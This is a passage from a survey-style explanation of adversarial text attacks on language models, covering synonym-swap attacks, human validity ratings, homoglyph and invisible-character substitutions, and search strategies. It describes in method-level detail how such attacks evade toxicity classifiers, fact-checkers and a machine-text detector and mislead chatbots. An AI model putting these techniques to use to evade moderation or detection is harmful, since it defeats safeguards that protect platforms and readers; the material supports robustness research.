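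*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) introduced a stricter version of TextFooler that raises the word-similarity floor to 0.9 and the sentence-similarity threshold to 0.98, and adds a grammar checker. In Chiang and Lee's count of its swaps against BERT, "other" words fell to 42.9%, but different forms of the original word rose to 43.2%, and right-sense synonyms still made up only 4.3%. In one news item, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed".

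The sentence check also has a weakness, because its scores don't reliably separate synonyms from other replacements. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each news item with candidates of one kind, such as antonyms or random common words, and measured similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder, as TextFooler does. Even with random common words, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms for the sense used in the text scored no higher than synonyms for another sense of the word.

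One swap in a window of 15 words leaves 14 words unchanged, and developers rarely train sentence encoders to tell apart sentences that share most of their words. Comparing whole texts made the similarities even higher. Two encoders trained further on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better, but still couldn't separate right senses from wrong ones. A stronger encoder trained on a billion pairs of texts did no better than the original. Attackers still rely on such checks. For example, *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025), an attack on large language models, takes its candidates from BERT and uses an automatic similarity score to judge whether the meaning has changed.

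The stricter TextFooler checks grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source program. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed the verbs by a rule that always produces bad grammar. On average, they changed 4.37 verbs per item and LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors. It found no error in "IBM to hires even more new workers". An attack that uses this checker can therefore introduce many wrong verb forms into a text and still pass.

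### How people rated the swaps

WordNet shows how a dictionary classifies a replacement, but only readers can judge whether it preserves the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) collected such judgments for four attacks on BERT: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, takes its candidates from BERT. The attacked texts were news items and Yelp reviews.

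For each attack, paid online workers rated 100 pairs of original and replacement words in isolation and another 100 in context, with the changed word highlighted in a short fragment of the text. Ten people rated each isolated pair and five rated each pair in context. They rated their agreement that the change preserves the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 4 is neutral and 5 is "somewhat agree". In a trial run, many workers accepted the pair "good" and "bad", so the researchers added a warning that fitting the same context is not enough. They also planted test pairs to catch careless answers.

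| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Share above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Every average is below neutral. Two results support Chiang and Lee's explanations. PWWS scored almost as well as TextFooler when people saw only the two words, but much worse when they saw the context, as one would expect if its synonyms often have the wrong sense. BAE required the highest sentence similarity of the four attacks, 0.936, but received the lowest ratings.

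Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole texts were valid, meaning that every swap in the text had an average rating of at least 5. If a share q of swaps is valid and an attack makes i swaps with probability p(i), the estimate is

P(valid) = Σ p(i) · qⁱ

If each swap has a 24% chance of being valid (q = 0.24), a text with two swaps has about a 6% chance of being valid, and a text with five has less than 0.1%. The estimated share of successful attacks that are valid was around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The paper's claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

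The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. The true share of valid texts would be higher if good swaps cluster, which they may, because some texts contain more words with close synonyms. Hauser and colleagues expect the true share to be lower, because readers are probably less willing to accept a text with several changes, even if each would pass alone. Nobody rated whole texts in this study, so the 96% to 99% figure is an extrapolation from single swaps. It also relies on a strict definition of validity, under which one poor swap out of ten disqualifies a text.

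### Is BERT robust after all?

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than published attacks suggest. Besides the ratings, they point out that the attacks fail more often under tighter similarity thresholds, and that a simple defence stops most of them. During training, they added a second copy of each text with up to 40% of its words replaced by random neighbours. This alone cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on news and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp reviews. They then had the trained model classify eight randomly altered copies of each attacked text and added up the results, which lowered the rates to 3.9% and 4.4%.

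The last two figures are probably too optimistic, because TextFooler attacked the model without the eight-copy step, which the researchers applied only to the finished texts. They acknowledge that a real attacker would face the whole system and could search for texts that survive it. The defence results also give little information about BERT as people normally use it, since even the better-protected model needed extra training to resist these words.

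The ratings also show that the attacks rarely tried good synonyms, so they can't show how the model would respond to them. A stronger case for robustness would need the model's error rate on many replacements that readers accept.

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people tried to fool a classifier by changing words while following rules about validity. They needed only a handful of queries, while the algorithms sometimes needed thousands, but the quality of the texts was about the same. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that people's replacements were significantly closer to the original words in embedding space than those of all but one of the automated attacks. Closer words didn't produce clearly better texts, so part of the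 difficulty may come from single-word substitution itself.

### Is WordNet too strict?

Chiang and Lee require a valid replacement to be at least a WordNet synonym of the original word. But *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a substantial fraction of the substitutes human annotators wrote had no direct WordNet relation to the original word. In "I read an amazing paper today", "thought-provoking" can reasonably replace "amazing", though the two words are not synonyms in general.

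In *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025) argue that a good substitute should fit its sentence and need not be a strict synonym. They asked 21 colleagues to choose between substitutes from an existing benchmark and substitutes from two language-model methods. Substitutes from their own method, which shows the model the original sentence next to a copy with the target word hidden, were chosen 43.8% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the benchmark's human-written substitutes. The respondents knew the researchers, so the result is only suggestive.

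*Swords* (Lee, Donahue and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, collected about 61 candidate substitutes for each of 1,132 words in context, from a thesaurus and earlier human suggestions. Up to ten people judged whether they would use each candidate if they were the author. A majority accepted 4.1 candidates per word on average, and 21.5% of the accepted candidates were missing from the thesaurus.

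This suggests that Chiang and Lee's 0.22 is too low, although the texts differ. But even if every pool of 30 contained all 4.1 acceptable words, about 26 unsuitable ones would remain. The number of acceptable words also depends on the standard. Counting every candidate that at least one person accepted raises it to 21.4 per word. An attacker's word only has to preserve the meaning and avoid suspicion, which may be easier than being a word the author would choose.

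Chiang and Lee also admit that no one rated their "other" words, and some are better than the label suggests. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed "major cardiovascular problems" to "enormous cardiovascular woes", which most readers would understand. But in the same text it also changed "Singapore" to "Malaysia", "arthritis" to "bursitis" and "painkillers" to "sedatives", which shows why Chiang and Lee distrust the category.

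The ratings from Hauser and colleagues partly fill this gap. In Chiang and Lee's count, WordNet synonyms in any sense and word forms together made up about 9% of TextFooler's swaps, but human raters scored 24% of its swaps in context above 5 out of 7. The samples differ and 100 swaps is a small number, but the raters must have accepted a fair number of "other" words. The true share of synonyms among TextFooler's swaps is probably closer to a quarter than to the 0.8% based on WordNet.

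### When the label survives but the meaning doesn't

Papers that propose attacks often report much better results from human readers. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered texts, and the labels agreed for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of entailment examples. These figures are consistent with the low ratings for single swaps, because a reader can tell that a review is hostile even if several of its words have been replaced with ones that mean something different.

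In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people texts from three sets of film and service reviews. The texts were no longer than 50 words, and some were original while others had been altered by one of nine attacks. Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. They correctly labelled 85.9% of the texts altered by TextFooler, which was not significantly different from the result for the originals. But when they saw TextFooler's texts beside the originals and judged whether the meaning was the same, their average rating was 2.47 on a scale where 2 meant "somehow", 3 "almost" and 4 "yes".

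The source of the candidates seems to matter. FGA, a faster version of the Alzantot attack, kept the label about as well as TextFooler, at 84.2%. The figure was 71.1% for BERT-Attack and only 55.4% for both BAE and CLARE, another attack based on a masked language model. Guessing between the two possible labels would give about 50%. Many of the "errors" that BAE and CLARE caused may therefore have been reasonable answers to a changed text. Counter-fitted neighbours were often poor synonyms but reversed the sentiment less often.

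The wording of the question also affects the ratings. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* warns that people may call two texts "similar" just because they differ by only a few words, and proposes asking whether the changes preserve the meaning. Similarity scores can also be too low. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), raters gave pairs of identical film reviews an average similarity of 4.13 out of 5.

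Rating whole texts instead of individual swaps can reverse the ranking of the attacks. BAE had the worst individual swaps in the ratings from Hauser and colleagues, but in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), English teachers preferred its texts to TextFooler's. They still rated altered texts much lower than the originals for fluency and meaning. The teachers probably preferred BAE's texts because it changes fewer words. In a news item about pensions that the paper reproduces, BAE changed two words and TextFooler changed ten.

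### What a successful attack shows about a model

If readers still give an altered text its original label, the model has made a real error, even if the new words are bad synonyms. TextFooler's results on short reviews probably include many such errors. If readers would change the label too, or can't tell what the text says, the attack hasn't shown that the model is wrong.

A classifier can make a real error on a strange text simply because the replacement words were rare in its training data. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original and replacement words appeared in that data. For TextFooler, the median was 736 occurrences for original words and 18 for replacements on news, and 4,240 and 19 on Yelp reviews. The replacements were also often relatively more common in texts with a different label. The attack therefore shows that the classifier relies on words it has rarely seen,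 which is a real weakness but a different one from failing to recognise an ordinary synonym.

One successful attack doesn't indicate how often the model fails, because the attacker searches for the few combinations that work, while ordinary users don't. Yang et al. (2023), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, propose measuring how common adversarial examples are among the possible substitutions. They use this to explain why a few chosen swaps easily fool BERT even though it handles real-world noise well.

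Whether a clumsy text is a threat depends on what the attacker wants. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that fake news altered to evade a detector must still convince readers, which it is unlikely to do if it refers to "Donald Hobo". Participants in their study suspected a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Odd wording matters less if no person will read the text or if the attacker only needs to convey the general message.

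If strict filters remove every candidate, an attack fails without testing the target model on any replacement, so the model's unchanged answer is not evidence that it can handle synonyms.

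## How are look-alike characters chosen, and why do they mislead models?

Swapping characters avoids most of the problems with synonyms. If people still read "terrible" after one of its letters has changed, the word keeps its meaning and part of speech. But the change may make the word unreadable or lead people to mistake it for a different word, so attackers need some measure of visual resemblance to choose look-alike characters. Researchers have tried several.

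### Pictures, names and a hand-made list

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) builds three pools of substitute characters for an attack called VIPER, short for "visual perturber". For the image-based pool, ICES, a program draws each character as a 24 by 24 pixel image and joins the rows of pixels into a vector of 576 numbers between 0 and 255. The candidates for a letter are the characters with the nearest vectors, as in a word embedding, but these vectors represent appearance rather than usage. Because the method compares only appearance, the pool contains both variants of a letter and different letters that resemble it, such as Greek Λ for "A" and "b" for "h".

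Pixel-by-pixel comparison is also very sensitive to position. In a 3 by 3 image where ink counts as 1 and blank paper as 0, a vertical stroke down the middle column has the vector (0,1,0, 0,1,0, 0,1,0). If the centre pixel disappears, the cosine similarity to the original stroke is 2/(√3 · √2), or about 0.82. If the whole stroke moves one column to the left, the similarity is 0, though its shape is unchanged. Eger and colleagues noticed a related flaw in ICES, which gives an ordinary "s" and a small raised "s" a low similarity.

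The description-based pool, DCES, matches characters by their official Unicode names, not their shapes. Two characters are neighbours if their names mention the same letter in the same case, so LATIN SMALL LETTER A WITH GRAVE (à) is a candidate for LATIN SMALL LETTER A. This rule keeps "b" out of the pool for "h", but a name can be a poor guide to appearance. Cyrillic и counts as a small letter I, though it looks more like a mirrored "n". Cyrillic р looks exactly like a Latin "p", but its name is ER, so the rule leaves it out of the pool for "p". On average, only four or five of a character's 20 neighbours appear in both ICES and DCES.

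The easy pool, ECES, has one candidate for each of the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters. Eger and colleagues picked these by hand, always choosing the same letter with a mark above or below it, such as ĉ for "c".

VIPER replaces each character in a text with probability p, choosing at random from up to 20 candidates. It never queries the target model or looks for important words. Eger and colleagues write that the probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to its distance from the original character, but they presumably meant closeness, since distance would favour the worst look-alikes. The difference affects only ICES, because all DCES candidates count as equally near.

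### Unicode's lists, trained encoders and users' own spellings

The Unicode Consortium publishes two lists of look-alikes. The confusables table covers characters that people are likely to mix up, even if the shapes differ slightly. A stricter list covers characters that fonts should draw identically, such as Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а". In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) took the look-alikes for their attack from the stricter list.

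A pair on either list may not look alike to a reader, because font designers can draw the two letters differently. Fonts can also make plain English letters look alike. In most sans-serif fonts, "rn" passes for "m" and a capital "I" passes for a lowercase "l". In July 2000, fraudsters collected passwords at paypaI.com, which has a capital "I" in place of the final "l" in "paypal".

A neural network trained on images can replace the raw pixel comparison. Boucher and colleagues ran the characters of one font through one such network, VGG16, and grouped the resulting vectors. The groups were similar to Unicode's official lists, which the researchers used so that others could reproduce their work.

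Plain pixel comparison can choose better look-alikes than a trained network. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) altered 400 pairs of words, using a different method for each word in a pair, and judged for themselves which was easier to read. They preferred the words from pixel comparison 73% of the time, compared with 66% for CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and 41% and 23% for two other image networks. TrOCR, a network trained to read printed and handwritten text, later won about half of its comparisons with the two best methods. It finds some candidates that pixel comparison misses, such as smaller copies and mirror images of a letter. Mirror images can be a problem, though, since a mirrored "b" is a "d".

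All of these pools rest on a guess about which spellings people will accept. In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues instead introduced ANTHRO, an attack that takes its candidates from more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online. It gives each spelling a code for its sound, treating look-alikes such as "0" and "o" as the same letter. The pool for a word consists of spellings that share its code and differ from it by only a few characters. Readers are probably less suspicious of an odd spelling if people already use it, but this method offers few candidates for words that nobody has had a reason to disguise.

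Other scripts need different pools. Most Chinese characters stand for a syllable with its own meaning, so a look-alike is often another common character. The characters 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end") differ only in which of two strokes is longer. Swapping them gives the model a familiar code point with the wrong meaning, so the attacker again faces the problem of wrong words. Chinese pools can also include characters that sound alike, since many people type by pronunciation and make these mistakes themselves. Tibetan script stacks letters above and below a root letter to form a syllable, and a dot marks the end of each syllable. The natural unit of a Tibetan pool is therefore the whole syllable, and each candidate differs from the original in one small part.

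### From code point to token

In 2021, Google Translate turned the English input "paypal" into "PayPal" in Russian. When Boucher and colleagues replaced one Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а", it returned "папа", the Russian for "dad".

The word "terrible" shows how this happens. In the lower-case version of BERT, "terrible" is a single entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000, and its vector reflects the many unfavourable sentences in which the word occurs. BERT's tokeniser finds the longest entry that matches the start of a word, then repeats the process on the remainder until it reaches the end. The table shows the result for four spellings. The splits in the second row are illustrative, and the third row assumes that the vocabulary has no entry for the letter with a stroke.

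| Spelling | Changed character | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| terrible | none | terrible |
| tеrrible | Cyrillic е (U+0435) | t, е, rri, ble |
| tɇrrible | Latin e with a stroke (U+0247) | a marker for unknown text |
| têrrible | Latin e with a circumflex (U+00EA) | terrible |

In the second row, the model receives four fragments that are common in other words but have rarely, if ever, appeared in this order in its training data, so it has to infer the word's meaning from the rest of the sentence. In the third row, a single character is missing from the vocabulary, so the tokeniser marks the whole word as unknown. All unknown words share one vector, so the model receives the same vector for an altered "terrible" as for an altered "wonderful".

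*TextBugger* explains that it is easy to push a word out of the vocabulary because a dictionary holds only a tiny fraction of possible letter strings. There are 26ⁿ strings of n letters, or about 209 billion for eight letters, so almost any change to a word's spelling produces one that the dictionary lacks.

The accent in the fourth row has no effect because this tokeniser strips accents before looking anything up. Seth and colleagues found that BERT's tokeniser undoes almost all ECES substitutions this way. For example, "Ťĥâňǩ ŷôǔ" reaches the model as "thank you".

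RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, and many large language models use tokenisers that can fall back on bytes, the units in which computers store text. The Cyrillic "е" takes two bytes in the most common encoding, so such a tokeniser can always represent it without a marker for unknown text. The damaged words no longer all share one vector, but the model still receives unfamiliar fragments.

Models that read text one character at a time also have trouble with look-alikes. Eger and colleagues trained a version of ELMo, a 2018 language model that builds each word's vector from its characters, on a billion words of text. They gave it a vector for each of the first 30,000 Unicode characters. Apart from a few standard cases such as "é", the nearest neighbours of "e" in the trained model looked nothing like an "e", and several were Chinese characters. Rare characters don't occur often enough in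 English text for the model to learn what they stand for.

### How much people can still read

Eger and colleagues asked six university employees and students, all with native or near-native English, to recover the original sentences from versions altered by VIPER. The error rate was the number of edits needed to turn a person's answer into the original, divided by the length of the longer of the two. Even when 80% of the characters were altered, the error rate was at most 7% on average, whichever pool VIPER used. ECES barely affected accuracy, as people reproduced 75% of those sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones, where they made ordinary copying mistakes.

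At a character error rate of 7%, about 30% of five-letter words would contain at least one error if the errors fell evenly (1 − 0.93⁵). The errors probably cluster in a few difficult words, so the real share should be lower. ICES was harder to read than DCES, partly because it can turn one letter into another and also changes digits and punctuation. Numbers were especially hard to recover, because readers can often work out a damaged word from the rest of the sentence but can rarely do this for a number.

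Seth and colleagues studied legibility with many more people and showed them words without a surrounding sentence. They altered 7,600 common English words of four to 14 letters and recruited 150 online workers. Each worker saw two altered versions of a word, without the original, and chose the more legible one or answered that both or neither were legible. Three workers judged each pair in the test set. All three gave the same answer for 49.1% of pairs, and two agreed on another 43.6%.

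Two settings controlled the alterations: the share of letters replaced, and the rank of the replacement among a letter's nearest neighbours. These settings were weak predictors of legibility, although attackers often assume that a text stays legible as long as they change only a few characters. A simple statistical model that used only the two settings classified 68% of the test words correctly as legible or illegible, while a version of TrOCR trained on the workers' judgments got 86.8% right. TrOCR receives a picture of the altered word beside the original, so it can take account of which letters changed and what they changed into.

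This version of TrOCR gives each altered word a legibility score s, and a score above 0 counts as legible. Training also fits the scores to the workers' choices between two versions w₁ and w₂:

P(w₁ is more legible) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

For example, if two versions score 1.5 and 0.5, the model predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. An attacker can discard every version that scores below 0, much as TextFooler discards words below its similarity threshold.

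ByT5, a language model that reads bytes rather than images, classified about 84% of the words correctly after training on the same judgments. Seth and colleagues suggest that it had already encountered look-alikes in web text, where people write "0" for "o". It could also have learned some look-alikes from the 20,000 training examples, which contain different words from the test set but draw on the same characters.

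Judging words in isolation has drawbacks. A reader who doesn't know that "ban" was originally "man" will find it legible, so the researchers left out three-letter words. The judgments are also somewhat cautious, because people can use context in running text to read some words that the workers rejected.

### Random substitutions

Eger and colleagues ran VIPER on four tasks: converting spelling to pronunciation, tagging words by part of speech, chunking (grouping words into phrases) and classifying toxic comments. They divided each score by the score on clean text. With DCES as the pool, replacing 10% of the characters cut the pronunciation score by 40%. With 40% replaced, all three part-of-speech taggers scored below 60% of their clean results. Chunking scores fell even further, and the largest drop in any test was 82%.

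The toxicity classifier's 30% loss understates the damage. The classifier looks the most robust because it lost that much only when VIPER disturbed 90% of the characters, but a model that guesses still scores 0.5 on this task. The score is the probability that the model rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. If the clean score were 0.95, a 30% loss would leave 0.665, more than 60% of the way down to guessing.

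The effect on toxic comments depended heavily on which words VIPER happened to change. At 10% disturbance, 24.1% of toxic comments received a lower toxicity rating, while only 3.2% of harmless comments received a higher one. In 55% of the successful cases, VIPER had altered at least one word from a list of 20 offensive terms. In one comment, a change to the offensive wording cut the combined rating for six kinds of toxicity from 3.29 to 0.11. In another, changing "he" had almost no effect. An attacker who first ranks words by importance should therefore need far fewer substitutions, and later attacks do rank words first. For example, *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024* (Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams, 2024) combined homoglyphs with an importance-based search to attack three misinformation classifiers.

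ECES and DCES damaged the models about equally, though people found ECES much easier to read. A model with no information about characters' shapes can't connect "ĉ" to "c" any better than it can connect a much stranger variant. An attacker therefore gains nothing against such a model by using the less legible DCES substitutions.

A different tokeniser changes this result. Seth and colleagues applied ECES to 2,000 comments and had Detoxify, a BERT-based toxicity classifier, rate them. The attack had a negligible effect because the tokeniser removed the accents. DCES did more damage, but the text became very hard to read once most of the letters had changed. Seth and colleagues' own candidates, chosen by image and filtered for legibility, lowered Detoxify's performance the most. The strength of a pool of look-alikes therefore depends on the target model, and Eger and colleagues' figures for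 ECES don't apply to BERT.

Seth and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3, a larger language model from OpenAI, could undo the changes. They gave it 1,000 altered words that workers had found legible and asked for the originals. It recovered fewer of these than of the same words altered with DCES, and it did worse as the share of altered letters rose. GPT-3 is several generations old, and it received each word without a surrounding sentence.

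### A mixed pool of look-alikes and neighbours

The mixed pool of *TextBugger* consists of five edits for each important word. For "foolish", they might produce the following:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete an inner letter | folish |
| Swap two neighbouring inner letters | fooilsh |
| Replace a letter with a look-alike or a nearby key | fo0lish |
| Replace the word with an embedding neighbour | silly |

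The attack keeps the edit that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, as long as the whole text's similarity to the original stays above 0.8. Suppose it can replace "foolish" with the look-alike "fo0lish" or the nearby word "silly". A classifier with a fixed dictionary treats "fo0lish" as an unknown word, but it has probably learned that "silly" is unfavourable, so the look-alike would lower its confidence more. The attack may choose a nearby word instead when the model associates that word with a different label.

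The neighbours come from ordinary GloVe vectors. The paper claims that this guarantees words of similar meaning, but GloVe neighbours can be opposites, such as "expensive" and "inexpensive". Some of the attack's successes may therefore come from swapping in a word with the opposite meaning, a risk that look-alike spellings avoid. According to the paper, human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts.

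TextBugger worked well on the commercial services of 2018. On long film reviews, its success rates against ten sentiment classifiers ranged from 65.7% to 100%, with 100% against Amazon's and Microsoft's services. It changed between 1.2% and 8.9% of the words. Against IBM's service, it succeeded on 97.1% of reviews, compared with 34.5% for DeepWordBug, an earlier attack that picks its edits at random. TextBugger tries several edits and keeps the best one, which probably explains part of this difference. The success rates cover all five edits together, so we can't tell from them how much the look-alikes contributed.

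### Homoglyphs that readers don't notice

"Fo0lish" is easy to read but obviously altered. Boucher and colleagues wanted changes that nobody would notice, and they used four methods: homoglyphs (look-alike characters), invisible characters, control characters that reverse the display order, and characters that delete their neighbours on the screen. In one test sentence, they replaced "j", "i" and "h" with the near-identical characters U+03F3, U+0456 and U+04BB.

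They searched for the best substitutions with differential evolution, which needs the model's output but no gradients. Each candidate solution is a list of numbers that encodes which positions to change and which homoglyph to use at each. The search starts with 32 random solutions. To improve one of them, it picks three others, a, b and c, and computes

new = a + F · (b − c)

where F is a fixed weight between 0 and 2. It mixes some of these numbers into the current solution and keeps the result if it damages the output at least as much as before. For translation, damage means the number of character edits that separate the new output from the old. The search ran for at most ten rounds, so it needed a few hundred queries per text. Translation examples took 432 seconds each on average, and toxic comments took 18.

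An attack could change at most five characters, but one change was often enough to do harm. For example, a single change sharply reduced a RoBERTa model's accuracy on textual entailment. IBM's toxicity classifier lost up to 75% of its performance on 250 toxic sentences when the attack used homoglyphs, reordering or deletion. Invisible characters had no effect on it, probably because its tokeniser discards them. Homoglyphs are harder to discard because they replace letters, so removing them would leave the word incomplete.

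Boucher and colleagues also tried to force a particular label. With five changes, they succeeded in up to 80.0% of entailment cases when they could see the model's scores and 79.6% when they could see only its label, which suggests that hiding the scores gives little protection. Without any attack, the rate was about a third, because one of the three target labels was always correct. Both attack figures are for the most successful of the four methods, which may not have been homoglyphs.

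Altered sentences made for Google's translation service also worked well against Microsoft's, and vice versa, though the researchers tested only 20 sentences because of the cost. This transfer is plausible if the damage happens mainly at the tokeniser, since most tokenisers of the time handled rare characters in similar ways.

*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same method to hide evidence from automated fact-checking systems. The attack could change any characters in a document, but it often changed those in names and main verbs, the words that connect a document to a claim. The changes misled the classifier that judges the evidence and interfered with the step that retrieves it.

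### Detectors and chatbots in 2026

Homoglyphs still mislead some classifiers in use today. In October 2026, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reported tests of a RoBERTa-based detector of machine-written text. The researchers replaced a growing share of the characters with homoglyphs and counted how many machine-written texts the detector no longer caught.

| Characters replaced | Texts that evaded detection | Average detection score |
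|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 41% | 0.584 |

At 5%, the attack changed about 15 characters per text. From 20% on, further changes had almost no effect. The average scores nearly match the share of texts still detected, as they would if nearly every text scored close to 0 or close to 1. The homoglyphs apparently reverse the detector's classification of some texts and barely change its scores on the rest.

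The paper attributes the errors to rare or unknown tokens. RoBERTa's tokeniser can encode any character as bytes, so rare tokens are the likelier cause. Changes of wording rarely fooled the same detector. A greedy search that took its candidate words from BERT found no useful replacement in 49 of 50 texts, and only 5% of texts evaded detection after three rounds of rewriting by a language model. If the detector relies on patterns spread across a whole text, as the paper suggests, a few new words have little effect on those patterns, while homoglyphs break up words throughout the text.

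The study tested only one such detector, on English text only, and the detector performed poorly in other respects. At its normal setting, it classified 76.3% of abstracts written by human scientists as machine-made. RoBERTa is also an old model, so the result applies to a kind of classifier that is still in use but provides little evidence about the large language models of 2026.

Those models cope much better. In May 2026, *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* described an attempt to write homework questions that chatbots would get wrong. Replacing characters in a textbook question rarely worked on its own. ChatGPT and Gemini answered one question correctly even after the researchers had changed nearly every character and people found it hard to read. The researchers suspect that the chatbots had memorised the standard questions and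 used them to fill in the missing parts.

They therefore rewrote each question so that it no longer matched the textbook, and inserted one of the homoglyphs that the chatbot couldn't identify. One standard exercise is to prove that the product of a nonzero rational number x and an irrational number y is irrational. The researchers changed x to 7x, with a look-alike in place of the 7. ChatGPT ignored the look-alike and proved the original statement about x and y. In another exercise, they replaced the 8 in "8-gallon jug" with a look-alike of 6, and Gemini's answer still used an eight-gallon jug.

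More substitutions sometimes helped ChatGPT. When the researchers put a look-alike of 7 in four places in a sum, ChatGPT took it for π each time, factored it out and did the rest of the calculation correctly. With only one look-alike in the sum, it read the character as a 1 and solved the textbook problem instead.

The method eventually worked on all 69 questions in the main experiment, taking an average of 1.54 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.67 for Gemini and changing about three characters per question. These figures don't measure how often homoglyphs fool chatbots in general, because the researchers had preselected the homoglyphs and kept trying until one worked. They don't report what share of homoglyphs the chatbots recognised. At least one question had no changed characters, so its new wording alone apparently fooled a chatbot.

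The choice to replace digits probably matters as much as the choice of homoglyphs. A chatbot can usually work out a replaced letter, because the rest of the word and the sentence leave only one sensible reading. It can't work out a replaced coefficient that way, since 7x and 5x are equally plausible. A person has no more context to go on, but can see that the character looks like a 7.

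## How does the size of the pool affect attack success?

The more candidates a pool holds, the more altered texts an attacker can choose from. Suppose a text has n editable words and the pool for word i holds kᵢ candidates. The attacker can keep that word or replace it in kᵢ ways, so the number of possible texts, counting the original, is

(1 + k₁) × (1 + k₂) × … × (1 + kₙ)

If an attack can edit nine words and has five candidates for each, there are 6⁹, or about 10 million, possible texts, since each word can also stay unchanged. With 50 candidates per word, there are 51⁹, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁵. At a thousand queries a second, testing every text would take just under three hours with five candidates per word and about 74,000 years with 50.

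Greedy search by word importance needs far fewer queries because it tries each candidate only once. It makes at most 9 × 5 = 45 candidate queries with the small pools and 9 × 50 = 450 with the large ones, plus ten to score the original and rank the words. The maximum number of candidate queries therefore grows tenfold, while the number of possible texts grows about 230 million times.

Yoo and colleagues compare this with the number of queries other searches need. Plain greedy search skips the ranking and tests every candidate for every unchanged word before each change, which takes up to 2,250 queries for nine words with 50 candidates each. Beam search does the same but keeps the b best texts at each step instead of one, so it needs about b times as many queries. For all these searches, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the pools, but for plain greedy and beam search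 it also grows with the square of the text's length.

None of these searches is certain to find the best text. Liu and colleagues point out that choosing the best combination of replacements is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case.

### How a larger pool can make an attack fail

If an attacker tests every possible text, adding candidates can never lower the success rate, because the larger pools still allow every text that the smaller ones did.

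Greedy search has no such guarantee. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a classifier rates the review "The film was charming and clever" as positive, and the attack succeeds if the score for "positive" falls below 0.5.

| Words in the review | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|
| charming, clever (original) | 0.95 |
| pleasant, clever | 0.80 |
| quaint, clever | 0.70 |
| charming, neat | 0.88 |
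| pleasant, neat | 0.45 |
| quaint, neat | 0.62 |

Suppose the pool for "charming" holds only "pleasant" and the pool for "clever" holds only "neat". The attack replaces "charming" first, then "clever", and succeeds with a score of 0.45. If the first pool also contains "quaint", the attack chooses it over "pleasant" because it gives a lower score, 0.70 instead of 0.80. Replacing "clever" with "neat" then lowers the score only to 0.62, and the attack fails. "Pleasant" and "neat" together would still succeed, but the attack never tries that combination.

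Liu and colleagues' local search can recover from this mistake. At each step, it considers adding a replacement, restoring an original word or exchanging one replacement for another, and makes the change that helps most. In the example, it would exchange "quaint" for "pleasant" and succeed. When Liu and colleagues allowed only additions, which turns the method into plain greedy search, the success rate was consistently lower.

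They also prove a guarantee for local search, which applies when a replacement never helps more after other replacements than it would have before them. Under this condition, if at least one pool holds more than two candidates, the final score for the wrong label is at least half the best possible score. That may not be enough to change the label, since a best possible score of 0.9 would guarantee only 0.45. Real models also violate the condition, as in the earlier "cinema" case, where the first replacement increased the effect of the second from 2.92 to 4.77 millionths. Liu and colleagues prove a more general bound that allows for such cases, but it weakens as the interactions between replacements grow stronger.

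When queries are limited, a larger pool can also make an attack less likely to succeed. With a limit of 100, the attacker in the nine-word example has 90 queries left after scoring the original and ranking the words, which is enough to try all 45 candidates in the small pools. With 50 candidates per word, those 90 queries cover all the candidates for the top-ranked word and 40 for the second. If the only useful replacement is for the third word, the attack runs out of queries before trying it.

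The best search method depends on how many queries the attack can make. Yoo and colleagues found that on film and Yelp reviews, ranked greedy search did relatively well with few queries, but plain greedy and beam search did better with more. On entailment examples, where the sentences are short, ranking did not help enough to justify the queries it used.

### Why each extra candidate tends to add less

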